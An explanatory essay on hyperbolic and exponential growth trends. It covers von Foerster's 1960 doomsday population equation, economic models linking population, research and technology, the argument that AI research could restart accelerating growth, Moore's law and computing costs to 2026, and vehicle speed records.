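Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assumed that growth slows as a population becomes denser, because its members compete for food and space. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes do follow such logistic curves. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so *Doomsday* treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might be better at overcoming hazards and improving living conditions, and growth would then speed up as numbers rose.

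They therefore made the growth rate a rising function of population, a₀N^(1/k), and solved the resulting equation. The solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left until the formula reaches infinity. They chose K, k and the final date to fit the estimates as closely as possible, which gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

with infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was about 7 per cent. This is almost exactly the hyperbola with a feedback exponent of 2. The population doubles in about half the time that remains, so with 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after that 17, and so on.

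The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the estimate had an error of 5.5 years, so the exact day was meaningless. Von Foerster chose the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday.

The three were more serious about the year. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population figures of their own times. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. That figure counts calendar years. Their hyperbola doubles infinitely many times in those last 68 years, whereas population had doubled only about four or five times between the time of Christ and 1958.

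They did not expect an infinite population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to get attention for birth control. Their paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level, which would have meant roughly halving the birth rate. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls von Foerster telling him that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks the paper's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

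Some readers took it seriously. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that critics wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that the three engineers defended their mathematics. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value.

### The formula and the actual population

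The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

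The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, when von Foerster's formula gave about 1.5 per cent, and it fell below the formula's rate around the mid-1970s. By then the actual population was well ahead of the formula's figure, so the formula took another two decades to overtake it. This is why SciTechDaily dates the formula's failure to about 1993, although the growth rate had started falling thirty years earlier. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports a similar point from the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, that von Foerster was right about the past just as the trend was changing.

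The forecast is too high even at the late end of its error range. If we move the date when population becomes infinite to 2032.4 and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, it gives about 15 billion people for 2020.

The formula would have failed before 2026 whatever families chose to do. In 2020 it required the population to grow by about 14 per cent a year. Women aged 15 to 49 make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have had to give birth about every 20 months. By 2025, each would have had to give birth about twice a year.

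The world had about 8.3 billion people on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes a "Doomsday Conference" held in Vienna that day.

### How technology turned into people

Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that cooperation raises growth but did not say how. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993. In his model, output depends on technology A, population N and a fixed amount of land:

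Y = A·N^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Income per person is then A·N^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land. Kremer assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that people have more children when income is above the level they need to survive, and that fewer survive when it is below. Income therefore returns to that level, and the population settles at a size proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

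Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Ideas can be shared without being used up, so a population twice as large improves everyone's technology twice as fast:

(dA/dt)/A = cN.

Under these assumptions, the population's growth rate is cN/(1−α), which is proportional to the population. The population therefore again follows a hyperbola with an exponent of 2.

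Even if technology does much less to speed up invention, the population can grow hyperbolically as long as better technology also leads to more inventors. The last equation corresponds to a feedback exponent φ of 1 for technology. If φ is ½ and α is two-thirds, the exponent for population falls only from 2 to 1.83, still far above the value of 1 that gives exponential growth.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Until the 1960s the annual growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. Von Foerster's formula implies nearly the same relation, with growth of 0.53 per cent a year at one billion people and 1.6 per cent at three billion. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both studies rely on the same kind of historical estimates.

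His other test compares isolated regions instead of using a time series. When the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated several human populations. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500, and Kremer found that they had. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas had about 0.4, and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania, smaller still, had simpler tools than the Australian mainland. The population of tiny Flinders Island, nearby, died out thousands of years after the sea cut it off.

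These results fit the model well, but five regions are a small sample, and they differ in more than size. Europe and Asia had more kinds of plants and animals suitable for farming, which would have supported denser populations and more technology even if the number of inventors had made no difference.

### The loop breaks when families have fewer children

The loop has three links: more people make more technology, more technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. The third link broke when incomes rose well above survival level and parents began having fewer children.

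Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Better food, sanitation and medicine first reduce the death rate, and the population grows rapidly because birth rates are still high. Later, birth rates fall too. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births for the family they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and women with paid work lose income if they leave it to raise children. Contraception makes it easier to have fewer children.

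Kremer's model allows for this slowdown. If technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person rises, and he assumed that population growth declines once income passes a certain level. Technology then raises living standards without adding more inventors. So the feedback that made the population grow faster for centuries eventually made people rich enough to end that acceleration.

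Women worldwide had an average of four children in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, quoted in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the reduction that von Foerster and his colleagues had called for. Some governments pushed for lower birth rates, most forcefully China's, but most of the change came from decisions by individual families, without central control.

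### Four stages since 10,000 BC

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits curves to estimates of world population from 10,000 BC to 2023. He divides the record into four stages:

| Period | Growth | What the curve implies if extended |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | About 0.2 billion people today |
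| 3000 BC – AD 1700 | Somewhat faster than exponential | About 0.8 billion today, infinity in 3130 |
| 1700–2000 | Close to hyperbolic | Infinity in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slowing | A peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

The curve for the second stage follows the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As the population increases, the second term comes to dominate and growth becomes hyperbolic. The same equation fits the third stage with different constants. Yakovenko dates the switch to this stage to about 1693, when the number of people added each year for a given population roughly quadrupled.

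He tests for hyperbolic growth by plotting the inverse of the population, 1/N, against time. If growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 2, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The data from 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, near von Foerster's date.

Yakovenko's fits imply that von Foerster was wrong to fit one hyperbola to two thousand years of population growth. Von Foerster's 1960 formula gives about 580 million people for 1700, which matches modern estimates. But its figure for AD 1 is too low, at 95 million, when the lowest modern estimates are about 170 million. Its figure for 10,000 BC is too high, at 16 million, compared with 4.5 million in Yakovenko's data.

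Yakovenko attributes the switch around 1700 to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. This fits his explanation, but it would also be true if some other cause had increased both population and fuel use. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) also dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700. He gets this date by assuming that humanity had to pass six unlikely steps to reach the Industrial Revolution, which he argues began a growth spiral and a terminal phase of human existence.

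### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s?

For the years since 2000, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that bends away from infinity:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²),

where t is the year. The curve peaks in 2030 and then falls as steeply as it rose. He borrowed this form from quantum physics, where two lines that seem about to cross can turn away from each other. To explain the timing, he argues that hyperbolic growth has to end when the time scale on which the population grows shrinks to about a human lifetime.

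The forecast already looks wrong. The UN estimate of 8.3 billion people for 2026 is above the maximum predicted for 2030. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko used are slightly lower than the UN's, but not by enough to change this. His curve also implies that the population should now be growing by about 0.4 per cent a year, less than half the actual rate.

The predicted decline is even less plausible. The curve falls from 8.23 billion in 2030 to 5.82 billion in 2062, a loss of 2.4 billion people. About 60 million people die each year, and the number is rising as populations age, so around 2.5 billion would die over that period anyway. The decline would require almost no births for three decades, or a catastrophe. The fall is this steep because the formula is symmetrical, which the data don't require.

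The length of a human lifetime does not seem to have limited population growth either. Several countries' populations have grown by more than 3 per cent a year, well above the world's peak of just over 2 per cent. World population growth could have kept accelerating for longer if parents had wanted more children.

Demographers instead project population from the ages of people already alive and assumptions about births, deaths and migration. The UN expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to Swiaczny, it keeps growing despite low birth rates because large generations are now reaching childbearing age. Populations have already started to shrink in 63 countries and territories, but those of 126 countries will probably keep growing until at least 2054.

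The UN's population forecast may be too high. Its recent revisions have moved the peak earlier, and Yakovenko expects more revisions to do the same. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick analysed 236 countries and estimate that world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026, meaning parents no longer have enough children to replace themselves. If current trends continue, they expect a peak of about 9 billion by 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report on their study. The peak dates in the three forecasts span more than fifty years, but none of the forecasts includes a return to accelerating growth.

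### Was output hyperbolic too?

While most people lived near survival level, output grew at about the same rate as population, so its growth also accelerated. Economists disagree about whether output followed one smooth curve or several separate exponentials.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson argued that world output has grown through a sequence of exponential "growth modes". He fitted three modes to estimates of output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The world economy as a whole has never grown at the industrial rate for long because, in his model, it is still moving from farming to industry.

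Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth brought a similar speedup, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion about the coming century, since there have been just two such transitions and his model does not explain what causes them.

In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single hyperbolic model to world output, with random shocks that make some periods faster than others. His exponent is about 1.55, so each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not believe this would happen, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it appears from its steady modern growth. He noted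 that in a model with limited natural resources, the economy could collapse instead.

Recent growth does not fit Roodman's curve well. Without the shocks, an economy with that exponent should be growing at nearly 9 per cent a year when it is 21 years from infinite output. The world economy is growing at about 3 per cent in 2026. Roodman acknowledged that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

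Ben Garfinkel, who also worked on the offence-defence models, objected in 2020 that the ancient data are too poor to support a hyperbola. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economists estimate it mostly by multiplying a guess at the population by an assumed income near survival level. Published estimates of the population range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from about 170 to 400 million for AD 1. Depending on the estimates used, population growth over those ten thousand years averaged 0.03 to 0.06 per cent a year. That range is so wide that nobody can tell whether growth gradually accelerated between the spread of farming and 1500 or stayed roughly constant.

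The figures after 1500 are more reliable, but they show only one great acceleration. Either a hyperbola or a switch from slow to fast exponential growth can fit it. The switch is closer to Hanson's account, and Yakovenko's break around 1700 also suggests one, although he uses the same kind of early estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. The choice affects forecasts, because on a hyperbola acceleration is normal and the recent slowdown is the exception. If growth instead consists of separate modes, another acceleration would need a new cause as important as farming or industry.

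### Steady growth needs more and more researchers

Since the population loop broke, technology has had to advance without a rapidly accelerating supply of people. The economist Charles Jones worked out what this means for growth in 1995. In his model, new technology depends on the number of researchers L and on existing technology A:

dA/dt = cL^λA^φ.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of new technology. If λ is ½, it raises output by only 41 per cent, perhaps because several teams make the same discovery. When λ is 1 and φ is below 1, this is the earlier case of weak feedback and a growing workforce, in which technology settles into growth at n/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Duplicated work lowers that rate to

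g = λn/(1 − φ).

If λ and φ are both ½ and the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year, technology also grows by 3 per cent a year, half as fast as it would if researchers did not duplicate each other's work.

Jones's main evidence came from the United States, where the number of scientists and engineers in research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s while economic growth did not speed up. If φ were 1, as some earlier models assumed, growth should have become several times faster. Later studies of particular technologies, including computer chips, also found that the same percentage gain took more and more researchers over time.

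A country can increase its number of researchers faster than its population by educating more people and moving more of them into research. In 2002 Jones estimated that about four-fifths of the growth in American output per person between 1950 and 1993 came from increases in education and in the share of people doing research. In the long run, though, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population.

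If the population shrinks, technology in this model approaches a ceiling, as Jones showed in a later paper on declining populations. Suppose technology is growing by 2 per cent a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 per cent a year, with λ equal to 1 and φ to ½. Technology will level off at four times its initial level. But the number of researchers does not have to peak when the population does, because many countries still employ few researchers and could add large numbers for decades.

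### Could AI restore the loop?

The essayist Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that AI could restart hyperbolic growth, an idea he called very speculative and credited mostly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, more wealth meant more food, which supported more people, some of whom invented things. After the demographic transition, wealth went into machines instead of more people. A tractor can do the work of many farmers, but it cannot invent a better tractor, so growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could do research, wealth would again produce more researchers, and their inventions would produce more wealth.

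Whether hyperbolic growth would resume depends on λ and φ. If we assume, for simplicity, that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to technology, Jones's equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(λ+φ), and growth is hyperbolic only if λ + φ is greater than 1. With a φ of ½ and a λ of ¾, the growth rate rises. With both at ½, growth is exactly exponential. If ideas become harder to find so quickly that φ is −1, the growth rate falls. The loop would be stronger if people also reinvested the extra output in building more AI, because the number of AI researchers could then rise faster than technology.

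Economists also object that AI may speed up some parts of the work and not others. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones pointed out in 2017 that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can limit growth. If AI did nine-tenths of the work on every invention instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. Further improvements to the AI would then add nothing until it could take over some of the remaining work. Clinical trials and long-term tests of materials would be especially hard to shorten, because the processes they measure take time.

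Full automation of research would remove the limit set by human labour, but the owners of the machines would still have to keep spending enough of their income on more research, and governments would have to let them. The population loop ended because parents chose to spend their time and money on things other than more children, not because the world had run out of food. Investors or voters might likewise have priorities other than research.

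In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. He calculated that over ten years AI could profitably take over about 4.6 per cent of the work in the American economy, at an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent. He based the savings on experiments with early chatbots and left out the possibility that AI would transform scientific research. His estimate is therefore a reason not to expect rapid growth from office automation alone, but it does not test Alexander's argument, which depends on AI making inventions.

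## Transistors and the cost of computing

Computing is the strongest case for the growth premise. The number of transistors on the largest chips has doubled about every two years since 1971, and engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. But growth in other measures of computing has slowed or stopped, and chipmakers kept the transistor count doubling only by putting more and more effort into research.

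### Moore's two forecasts

A transistor is an electronic switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, combines many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging, but a more complex chip is more likely to have a defect, and beyond some number the waste outweighs the saving. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he put the number with the lowest cost per component at 50 and wrote that it was doubling every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from only five data points.

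The forecast held, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines fitted 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these explained a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 for "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on wiring and insulation. Engineers had almost exhausted such improvements, and he thought they could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would double the number of components every 1.7 years, and Moore predicted a doubling time of about two years by the end of the decade.

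If the number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling every year after 1975, the largest chip of 2026 would have about 10^20 transistors, about 400 million times the actual number. Moore's second forecast, a doubling every two years, gives 3 trillion from the same starting point, about nine times the actual number. It came much closer because Moore asked what had caused the growth and whether each cause could continue. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* notes that the two-year doubling held for about 40 years and that Moore denied ever having given the often-quoted figure of 18 months.

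### Transistor counts to 2026

The table uses the manufacturers' own counts, and switches in 2017 from general processors to AI chips, which had become larger.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | – |
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 2.0 years |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 2.1 years |
| 2017 | Nvidia V100 | 21 billion | 1.9 years |
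| 2024 | Nvidia B200 | 208 billion | 2.1 years |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | 2.9 years |

Over the 55 years, the count doubled 27 times, or once every two years. The growth is steady, but the last two rows depend on what counts as one chip. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, each with 104 billion transistors. Its predecessor, the H100 of 2022, had 80 billion on a single piece. The total grew 2.6-fold in two years, but the number per piece grew only 1.3-fold. The number per piece has doubled every three years since 2017. Growth has slowed similarly in phone processors, which have to stay small. Apple's had 8.5 billion transistors in 2019 and 19 billion in 2023, a doubling every three and a half years.

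### A century of computation per dollar

Kurzweil argues that Moore's law is only the latest part of a much longer trend. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines built during the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, telephone relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. By his figures, computation per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

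He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips, based on his rule that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. He was partly right, since manufacturers now stack memory and join several pieces of silicon in one package. But the stacked parts are still silicon chips, and no successor to the silicon transistor has taken over. The rule is also based on four past transitions. A replacement was ready each time, but that doesn't explain why one always should be.

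Kurzweil also predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. One of the best consumer graphics cards of that year cost about $1,000 in 2001 money and performed about 660 trillion low-precision operations per second, a thirtieth of his figure. His curve also showed calculations per dollar doubling about once a year from the mid-2000s. Two researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling only about every two and a half years.

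But the acceleration before then was real. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six series, measuring data storage, data transmission and speed of calculation both as performance and relative to cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines and fitted curves with the same form as the solutions of the feedback equation, letting the exponent φ vary. In all six series, φ was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, which means that growth was faster than exponential and doubling times shrank.

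A φ above 1 would mean infinite performance at a finite date, but Nagy and colleagues found the dates far too uncertain to be useful. The data ruled out a single exponential, but a hyperbola, two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential all fitted about equally well, and their forecasts differ enormously. Nagy and colleagues also warned that a curve may fit past data well and still not predict anything. Their φ doesn't measure feedback alone, since growth in the number of researchers would raise it even if existing computers were no help in designing new ones.

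### Measures that went different ways

Exponential trends are surprisingly common in information technology, according to MIRI, an AI research institute, but even measures of the same chips have followed different trends. Some writers nonetheless expect every digital technology to improve exponentially. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes the book *The Second Machine Age*, which describes technical progress in general as "improving exponentially".

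| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Transistors per package | Doubling every 2 years, 1971–2026 |
| Clock speed | Doubling every 2.7 years until 2004, then up 1.6-fold in 20 years |
| Calculations per unit of energy | Doubling every 1.6 years until about 2000, then a little over every 2.5 |
| Calculations per dollar, graphics processors | Doubling every 2.5 years, 2006–2021 |
| Transistors per dollar | Rising for decades, now flat or falling by one analyst's reckoning |

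Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from 740,000 in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004. The fastest ordinary processor of 2024 reached 6.2 billion, but would have reached about 670 billion if the earlier trend had continued. Moore explained in 1965 why smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area. This held as long as engineers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors. By the mid-2000s, lowering it further made transistors leak too much current when they were switched off, so a faster clock produced more heat than a chip could shed. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, use clock speed as an example of a poor measure of progress because its trend ended while others continued, though someone choosing a measure in 1995 could not have known that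 it would.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once instead. Performance since the 2000s has grown mostly through better chip designs and more processor cores working in parallel, according to *Moore's Law is not Dead* by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Extra cores speed up only work that can be divided among them. If 5 per cent of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster.

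AI calculations are unusually easy to split into parts that run in parallel, so AI chips have improved much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia's V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its B200 about 2,250 trillion, an 18-fold gain in seven years. The B200 reaches 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for some AI work. The gain is 72-fold if a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The B200 also costs several times as much as the V100, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance on either measure.

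Moore's original argument centred on the falling cost per transistor, and that trend may have ended. *Moore's Law broken?*, a newsletter from the analyst firm TechInsights, argues that the classic version of the law is broken. Over two years, inflation of 4 per cent a year raises costs by 8.2 per cent, so if density grows by only 7 per cent in that time, each transistor costs more than before. More complex manufacturing raises the cost further.

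### Eighteen times the researchers

Better computers help make better chips in two ways. Engineers use them to design circuits and control factories, as the investor Steve Jurvetson describes in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). Moore suggested in 1965 that automated design might turn a logic diagram directly into a chip. Better chips also sell in greater numbers, which pays for more research. Demand for synthetic DNA never grew in this way, which is how Carlson explains its slower progress.

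But the research needed for each doubling kept growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the wages of skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired rather than a count of actual people. Chip density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year over the period, so the percentage growth per researcher halved about every ten years.

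The factor of 18 depends on which spending is counted. In Bloom and colleagues' working paper, a narrower measure of relevant research gives a factor of 8, and a broad one gives 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, but that mostly reflects the company's growth since 1971, when it was young and tiny. According to the blog Nintil, a later study applied the same method outside the United States and also found progress getting more expensive.

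The economist Brad DeLong objects to calling this "harder". In *Must-Read* (2017), he points out that a modern doubling takes a chip from about 32 million times its 1970 density to 64 million times, while the first doubling took it from one to two. He finds it natural that the later step needs more people. By his measure, researchers have become far more productive. Density grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 with 18 times the effort, so each researcher added some 165,000 times as many transistors.

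The two views agree once we write the result as a feedback exponent. Bloom and colleagues use the equation

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S,

where A is chip density, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder. Multiplying both sides by A gives dA/dt = αSA^(1−β), so φ is 1 − β. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, which makes β 7/35, or 0.2, and φ 0.8. Existing technology helps a great deal, as DeLong says, but too little to keep growth exponential by itself.

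Most other fields have much weaker feedback. The exponents in the table follow from the values of β in the working paper.

| What grows | Halving time of research productivity | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 10 years | 0.8 |
| Sales of American companies | 6 years | −0.1 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 13 years | −2.4 |
| Corn yields | 7–11 years | −6.2 to −3.5 |

A negative exponent means that existing technology makes further gains harder on balance, even in absolute terms. Chips have the strongest feedback of the cases for which Bloom and colleagues estimate β, except for cotton by one measure, which shows research productivity rising slightly.

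### Self-reinforcing or paid for?

With a φ of 0.8 and research effort fixed at its 1971 level, chip density would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. That is the density the industry actually reached in 1991. Growth was exponential because research effort kept rising. With the tools alone, it would have slowed every year.

Whether that makes the growth self-reinforcing depends on why research effort rose. If each 1 per cent gain in chip density raises research effort by 0.2 per cent, for example through higher sales, the two loops together have an exponent of exactly 1. Bloom and colleagues favour something like this, since computing has so many uses that demand kept rising as chips improved. But effort could have grown for other reasons, such as military spending or a richer world economy, in which case outside causes partly drove the exponential growth. Their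 data show that effort and density rose together, but not how much of the rise in effort was due to better chips.

Either way, research effort cannot outgrow the workforce forever. If it grew only as fast as the workforce, at about 1 per cent a year, growth in transistor density would fall towards 1/0.2, or 5 per cent a year, and density would double every 14 years. That point may be decades away, because chip research employs a very small share of the workforce.

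The cost of building chip factories is also rising. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson, who said in 2004 that it doubles every three years. This trend has slowed too. If the cost had continued to double every three years, the $10 billion factory that Carlson described in 2013 would now cost about $200 billion, far more than any chip factory does.

### A target as well as a trend

The exponents of the two loops need not add up to 1 every year. The pace may have been steady partly because the industry was aiming for it. Intel's *Moore's Law* describes the law as the principle that guided chip development, and the Computer History Museum describes the pressure on engineers to comply with it. Kurzweil quotes IBM's head of basic science, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals".

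A shared schedule was useful because no company makes a chip alone. Each new generation of chips needs finer printing machines, purer materials, new design software and customers with products to put them in, and a supplier that is ready years before the others loses money. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what every part of the supply chain had to achieve and when. Companies could then raise their research spending by whatever the next doubling required, which would explain why effort grew just enough to keep the doublings on schedule.

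Jurvetson offers evidence that this is not a complete explanation. The builders of the early machines on Kurzweil's chart did not know they were on a curve, because nobody had drawn it yet, and he sees no lasting effect of the Great Depression or the world wars on the trend. However, Nagy and colleagues cite a study by the economist William Nordhaus that found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Computing grew quickly before Moore's forecast, though at a changing rate, so a target cannot explain why computers improved, but it may explain why transistor counts rose so steadily.

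Setting a target also does not solve technical problems. Intel planned a new generation of chips for about 2016 but could not make it in large numbers until 2019. In *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, the analyst Linley Gwennap wrote that TSMC was trying to introduce a new generation every two years, but that its 3-nanometre chips would ship three years after the previous generation, with a smaller gain in density. Names such as "3-nanometre" are labels and no longer give the size of any part of the chip.

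### The law in 2026

TSMC's plans imply a much slower rise in density than Moore's law. Its A14 process, due to enter production in 2028, will fit 20 per cent more logic into the same area than the 2-nanometre process of 2025, according to a report that Human Progress quotes. A gain of 20 per cent every three years would double density in about 11 years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that another process, A16, has been delayed until 2027. TSMC now plans small yearly improvements for phone chips and larger ones every two years for AI chips.

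Chip companies disagree about whether Moore's law still holds, and each has a commercial interest in the answer. TSMC, which sells denser chips, said in 2019 that it did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells complete systems and better designs, has said for years that it doesn't and still says so, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post. The same post reports that an international industry roadmap has delayed several of its targets for shrinking transistors, partly because advanced packaging makes shrinking less urgent. TechInsights and Gwennap, independent analysts with less at stake, both describe smaller gains in density.

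People have wrongly announced the end of Moore's law before. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) recounts Moore's experience of seeing engineers pass limits they had expected. This time, though, the slowdown already appears in measured transistor density and in manufacturers' plans.

For now, packaging keeps the transistor count rising, but joining two pieces of silicon also roughly doubles the silicon the customer pays for. All About Industries' *Why TSMC is not only relying on transistor size* explains that moving data between the pieces and their memory is becoming the main obstacle. Extra transistors may therefore sit idle until data reaches them. AI companies are still buying, and Tom's Hardware notes that cost matters less for AI chips than for phones. As long as that lasts, transistor counts can keep rising even if each transistor no longer gets cheaper.

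## Vehicle speed: successive technologies, then a halt

Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. This held for vehicle speed for more than a century, as trains, piston aircraft, jets and rockets set records in turn. But no crew has travelled faster than Apollo 10's three astronauts did in May 1969.

### Each technology levelled off

Until the nineteenth century, nothing carried people faster than a galloping horse, at about 48 km/h. The steam locomotive Rocket reached about the same speed in 1829, and a German electric railcar reached 210 km/h in 1903. Aircraft and rockets went much faster, but the top speed of each type of vehicle rose quickly for a few decades and then rose more slowly or stopped rising.

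| Technology | Period of fast growth | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Piston aircraft | 77 km/h (1909) to 709 km/h (1934) | 855 km/h (2017) |
| Jet aircraft | 976 km/h (1945) to 3,332 km/h (1965) | 3,530 km/h (1976) |
| Crewed rockets | 1,004 km/h (1941) to 39,897 km/h (1969) | 39,897 km/h (1969) |

The speed record for piston-engined aircraft doubled about every eight years until 1934, then rose by only a fifth over the next 83 years. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, but jets and rockets do not need propellers.

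The jet speed records follow a complete S-curve. They rose by 347 km/h between 1945 and 1955, by 2,008 km/h in the next ten years, and by 198 km/h in the eleven years after that. They have not risen since 1976. The rapid rise began in 1956, when a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the old record by 38 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that this flight equalled 19 years of progress at the previous rate.

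A technology can improve further after a long slow stretch. The railcar's 1903 record stood until 1931, yet a French train on ordinary wheels reached 575 km/h in 2007. Jet engines also revived the car record, which was rising by about 3 km/h a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 264 km/h a year afterwards, according to AI Impacts (2019). The current car record, 1,228 km/h, dates from 1997.

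### Steeper than an exponential

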